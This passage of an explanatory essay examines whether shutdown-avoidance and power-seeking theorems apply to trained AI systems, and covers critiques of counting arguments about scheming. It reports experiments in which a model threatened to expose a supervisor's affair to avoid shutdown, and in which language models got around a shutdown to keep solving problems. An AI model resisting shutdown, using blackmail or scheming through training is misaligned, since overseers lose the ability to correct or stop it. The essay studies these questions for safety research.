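(1 − γ)(1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which gives the following differences in POWER:

| γ | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.227 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.99 | 0.124 | 0.248 | 0.250 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
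| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

The difference stays at ¼ if we let the noise disappear before γ approaches 1, but it becomes zero if we let γ approach 1 first, however little noise there is. It depends on whether a random jump is likely within the agent's effective horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

More generally, POWER at γ = 1 is equal at all states whenever every transition has positive probability. The share of time the agent spends in each state then depends on its policy but not on where it starts, so the same long-run averages are available from every state. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER varies continuously with γ in any one environment, including at γ = 1. The table is consistent with this, because the drop gets steeper as the noise gets weaker.

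Equal POWER doesn't make the agent indifferent between its actions, though. In the four-outcome example, an agent that maximises its average reward still goes to the end state with the highest reward, and returns there when a jump gives it another chance. Shutdown is best with probability ¼ for every ε below 1. The noise removes the permanent advantage of being in one state instead of another, but not the agent's reason to avoid shutdown.

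A different kind of noise makes an agent that maximises average reward indifferent between all policies. Gunter and colleagues note that any environment becomes "safe" by their definition if we add a 1/N chance of permanent shutdown at every step. Every policy then reaches shutdown within N steps on average, so all policies have the same long-run average reward. But an agent with a discount rate γ below 1 acts as it would without the noise at a discount rate of γ(1 − 1/N). If N is one million and each step takes one second, the agent has about 12 days on average in which to resist being shut down sooner. Gunter and colleagues accept that a small chance of shutdown at every step is not an adequate safety measure.

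### Environments without symmetry

Choosing the environment at random doesn't substitute for symmetry. If we draw every next-state distribution independently from the same source, all m actions are interchangeable, so each is best with probability 1/m and none corresponds to shutdown. A useful result about random environments would have to preserve some structure, such as an agent having more options when it stays on.

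An agent can tend to stay on even if none of its other options is an exact copy of shutdown. Suppose shutdown leads to one certain outcome, while staying on allows 100 plans, each with k equally likely outcomes of its own. When k is above 1, no swap of outcomes turns shutdown into one of the plans. Let the utilities of all the outcomes be drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Shutdown is then best with probability 1/101 for k = 1, about 0.11 for k = 4 and about 0.40 for k = 100, so the agent still tends to stay on in all three cases.

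Computer chess provides an example in an irregular environment that nobody designed to illustrate the result. Programs that assign random scores to positions still play better when they search further ahead, which is called the Beal effect. If a move gives a player more legal moves later, the search reaches more positions after it, and the best of many random scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. The programs therefore favour mobility, which also helps to win real games. However, the scores apply to board positions, so this example also depends on the choice of what to count as a state.

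## Do trained systems' goals behave like random draws?

We could infer a trained system's likely behavior from the orbit theorems' counts if training were about equally likely to produce any permutation of a reward function, but several critics deny that it is.

### Values that could easily have been different

Thorstad calls permutations of an agent's values "motivationally inert". Suppose an agent in the eight-state environment gives the shutdown state a value of 3 and every other state a value of at most 2, so it shuts down. Swapping the values of shutdown and a state on the right gives an agent that goes right. But the swapped values have no influence on the original agent. They matter only if it could easily have acquired them, for example through slightly different training.

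He illustrates this with a choice between helping an old woman across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. One of the two permutations of these values favours robbery. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime ranks highest in 18 of the 24 permutations. But adding these crimes hardly raises the chance that he would have grown up to commit one, because his upbringing didn't pick a permutation at random.

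These are the counts from the four-outcome example, with helping in place of shutdown. But this version is persuasive partly because we already know a lot about how people acquire values. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to learn, at least as well as a person does, that disempowering humanity is wrong. This expectation also needs an argument, because an agent can know what people value without acting on it.

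### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

Thorstad also argues that the theorems support a weaker claim than the one they are used to support. The argument that AI threatens humanity's existence requires what he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain aims so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Shutdown avoidance enters the argument later, as a reply to people who propose switching such an agent off. It implies that an agent already on a catastrophic course would resist shutdown, but gives no reason to think agents will take such a course.

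Turner and colleagues connect the two only through their conjecture about patient agents and resources, and they don't say when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. Thorstad replies that an agent with high POWER is simply well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales. Like Gallow, he denies that an agent pursues everything that would be useful to it. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the rule of law.

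Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that the relevant situations are those where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe and people ask it to stop. Such a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, so an agent that usually prefers to stay on might make an exception in these cases. Counting over all reward functions doesn't measure how often this would happen. The objection is strong against the conclusion that agents will cause a catastrophe, but weaker against the more modest worry that they will resist correction while doing ordinary damage.

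### Turner's own reservations

Turner now has strong doubts about applying the theorems to trained systems, partly because he thinks a reward function is not a goal. In 2023 he described one of his essays about the theorems as correct in its technical claims but practically irrelevant to making AI do what people intend.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network according to the rewards that follow. In a simple version, the change to the network's parameters θ after an action a in state s is

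Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s),

where α is a constant, R is the reward, and the last factor is the direction that most increases the probability of taking the same action in that state again. The reward therefore controls how strongly the algorithm reinforces what the agent just did. (Most current methods replace R with the amount by which the result exceeded expectations.) Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the reward or to seek more of it.

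Suppose an agent visits neither the shutdown state nor some other state X during training. If we permute the reward function by swapping the rewards of these two states, every update stays the same, so training produces the same network. The agent therefore behaves the same way, even if the swap changes which policy is optimal.

Turner also points out that trained systems don't follow optimal policies. The retargetability results of Turner and Tadepalli allow for this, but they still count permutations of a parameter such as the reward function, and Turner's remaining objection is that people would never specify most of those permutations. Designers can't choose a separate reward for each of a trillion states, so they reward features they can observe, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man or touchdowns in a football game. Permuting such a reward function over all states usually produces one that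 rewards a patternless set of screens.

### Rewards built from features

To take this into account, Turner considers rewards of the form

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where each φ measures a feature of the state and each w is the weight that the designer gives to that feature. We then permute the weights instead of the rewards of individual states.

In one of his examples, an agent that maximises its average reward can go left, where there are two end states, or right, where there are three. If all five have different rewards, going right is best in three fifths of the permutations. The reward could instead depend only on the shape drawn on each end state, with a triangle on both states on the left and a circle or a star on each state on the right. There are then only three weights to permute, one for each shape. The triangle has the highest weight in a third of the permutations,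 so going right is best in the other two thirds.

Features can also weaken the tendency, as in the earlier case of an agent that cares only about whether it is running.

Permuting the weights sometimes has no effect. Suppose the features are the agent's coordinates on a grid, and going left ends at (−1, −1) while going right ends at (1, 1). Going right is then worth w₁ + w₂ and going left is worth −(w₁ + w₂). Swapping the weights doesn't change their sum, so if the sum is negative, both permutations favour going left.

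The swap argument still works when we restrict the goals we consider, as long as the swap turns each goal that favours the smaller set of options into one that favours the larger set and is still among the goals we consider. We therefore need to know which goals are plausible before we can count them.

Turner's example of the strategy game *StarCraft II* shows how much can depend on the designers' choice of reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end of the game. If every weight is negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away, after which losing the game doesn't affect its reward. If every weight is zero, training changes nothing, and the untrained network soon loses. If at least one weight is positive, the agent learns to gather that resource, which requires it to survive. We can predict survival without counting permutations because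 designers usually choose a positive weight. Turner concedes that most of this was obvious without the theorems.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, permute the goals an agent might have learned instead of the rewards that trained it. They assume that the agent learns a goal we can describe as a reward function, and that this function may differ from the one used in training. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in the states it visited are optimal.

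In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. This training was compatible with either of two goals, getting the coin or reaching the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a state it has never visited, where one action shuts it down. They assume that:

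- there are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative;
- the agent can't get from the new state back to any state that it visited in training;
- the discount rate γ is high;
- the agent's goal is a uniformly random member of the training-compatible set.

In their model, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once. Let this reward be r, and let X be another state, with reward x, that the agent can reach and keep returning to. Let V be the discounted number of visits to X, where a visit on the next step counts as 1. V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so we can assume V > 1.

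If shutting down is optimal, then r ≥ Vx, so r is larger than x (unless both are zero). If the two rewards are swapped, returning to X repeatedly is worth at least Vr, while shutting down is worth only x. Since Vr > r > x, shutting down is no longer optimal. If there are n such states, Turner and Tadepalli's bound for several swaps applies, so the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals.

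This requires the swapped goals to be compatible with training too. Krakovna and Kramar reason that they are, because the swap affects only states the agent never visited and so can't change the rewards received in training. But if the agent could have entered X during training and chose not to, a goal that gives X a very high reward would have made that choice a mistake, so that goal isn't compatible. The argument holds if the unvisited states were out of reach during training, as a new CoinRun level would be.

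The result also depends heavily on the assumption that no reward is negative. Suppose γ = 0.99 and there are three other states where the agent can stay forever. Staying in one of them is worth 100 times its reward, while the shutdown reward counts only once. If all four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best with a probability of one in four million, far below the theorem's upper limit of ¼. If they are uniform between −1 and 1, the probability is about ⅛, because shutdown is almost always best when the other three rewards are negative. If the rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4, shutdown is best in all 24 permutations.

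### An unattended snake

Thorstad mainly objects to the assumption that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with training. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will very probably leave the albino snake alone too, but Krakovna and Kramar's assumption implies that no earlier experience would make walking away more likely than the other options.

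If a goal assigns rewards by weighting features, such as whether an act is theft, the situations an agent has met fix those weights. The same weights then apply to new situations. Swapping the rewards of two unfamiliar states would usually give a goal that no set of weights can produce, so the set of plausible goals isn't closed under the swaps that the proof relies on.

The assumption is even harder to accept for language models. If a state is the whole text of a conversation so far, nearly every conversation soon reaches a state that never occurred in training. A model with a uniformly drawn goal would then behave arbitrarily in nearly every conversation and be useless as an assistant.

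CoinRun shows that training can still leave an agent's goal undetermined in an important way. The coin was always at the end of the level, so training couldn't separate the two, and the agent learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin. This goal was wrong but closely related to the intended one. Thorstad cites a similar case in which an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. In both cases, a reasonable way to predict the error would be to ask what had accompanied the reward in training. Counting permutations would give these goals the same weight as countless others unrelated to the task.

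### Counting functions or counting networks

The same problem is central to a dispute about *scheming*, which is when an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the argument that training is likely to produce schemers because schemers can have almost any long-term goal, while a system that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific one.

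*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies with a parody. A neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all the examples. A function drawn at random from these would get about 0.005 per cent of the remaining problems right. Such networks do generalise, although by the logic of the counting argument this one should have learned nothing beyond its examples.

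In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately produced networks that failed to generalise. These networks classified nearly all their training data correctly but got less than 53 per cent right on new data, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Ordinary training passed close to such networks but reached one with 98.5 per cent accuracy.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, answered the parody by arguing that we should count settings of a network's parameters, or programs, instead of functions, because many more of them produce a simple function than a complicated one. Suppose a program is exactly one megabyte, or 8 million bits, long. If it stores its examples in a table that fills half of this space, 4 million bits remain free, which allows 2^4,000,000 different programs. If it instead uses a general rule that takes 1,000 bytes, nearly 8 million bits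 remain free. Programs that use the rule then outnumber programs that use the table by a factor of about 2^3,992,000, even though almost all functions that fit the examples are useless.

This is closely related to giving simple goals more weight, and it doesn't settle which goals a network will have. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that a program that takes its goal from whatever random bits are in memory can be shorter than one that specifies a helpful goal. Counting such programs could therefore still favour schemers. The commenter added that a capable schemer would give correct answers throughout training, so good test results don't rule it out. Hubinger and Turner agree that nobody understands the parameters of neural networks well enough to do the count properly.

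Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has a separate goal to count. If one part of a network stored its goal and another computed how to achieve it, we could imagine filling the first part at random. They think training is unlikely to produce this separation, because a network that specialises in its task is more efficient. On their view, a goal is a description of a network's behaviour, so it makes little sense to imagine changing the goal while leaving the rest of the network alone.

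The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and we choose a chord of the circle at random. The chord is longer than the triangle's sides with probability ⅓ if we choose its endpoints uniformly on the circle, ½ if we choose its distance from the centre uniformly, and ¼ if we choose its midpoint uniformly inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how to choose the chord.

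A reader objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the total under almost any reasonable way of drawing goals. The author replied that this is also a counting argument, applied to ways of drawing goals. Most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse might give it no legs, but evolution selects for legs. The comparison shows that selection can make a rare property common, but we have to study training to learn whether it selects strongly enough for the goals we want.

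### What language models do when they face shutdown

Experiments can directly show what a trained system does, but researchers have to infer its goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a review of research on scheming, distinguishes having a goal that conflicts with what people want from having a propensity to pursue it.

Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. So a trained model can resist shutdown in at least one situation. But we would expect the same threat whether the model was trying to preserve itself, trying to finish its work, or continuing the story in the way the emails suggested.

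Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that some of the most capable models usually got around the shutdown and carried on. When told to allow the shutdown, some models almost never resisted, but one still often did.

Thorstad notes that the models had a task to complete and, at first, no instruction to put shutdown ahead of it. He compares this to a dog that would rather eat something it found in the street but drops it when told to. An agent may prefer to stay on in general and still prefer to shut down when asked. A request can also be evidence that something has gone wrong, which changes what the agent should expect if it continues. An experiment that tests for disobedience therefore has to make the request clear.

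A follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this with three leading models. Resistance disappeared completely when the researchers explained how to comply with the shutdown. It also disappeared when they told the models the reason for it, that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. This reason should have given a model with a self-preservation goal more cause to resist, so confusion about the instructions is the more likely explanation. The result is also evidence against a uniform draw from the training-compatible goals, because such a draw would make a model likely to avoid shutdown in every unfamiliar situation, however clear the request.

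A model's response to one prompt doesn't identify its goal, whether the model complies or resists. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise and explain the problem, but a model with other goals could have given the same answer.

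Other researchers have tried to train agents' attitude to shutdown directly. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad also discusses, trained agents to collect coins on small grids where an agent could change how long the game lasted. They rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible in the time available while showing no preference between shorter and longer games. They measured the second property by

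−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

where L is the length of the game. With two possible lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, and 0 if it always chooses the longer game. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

At least in these simple environments, then, designers can make neutrality about shutdown common, even though it would be rare in a random draw. But neutral agents perform worse. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 100, an agent that always chooses the long game collects 100, while a neutral one averages 50.5. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax and doubts that it is worth accepting without better evidence that agents will resist shutdown.

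None of these experiments measures how often training produces a given goal. Running one model a thousand times gives a thousand samples of its behaviour but only one sample of a trained system. Adding models from other companies helps less than it seems to, because developers use similar data and methods. To estimate the distribution of goals, researchers would have to repeat the whole training process many times from different random starting points, then test each system in situations where self-preservation, finishing the task and following instructions lead to different actions.
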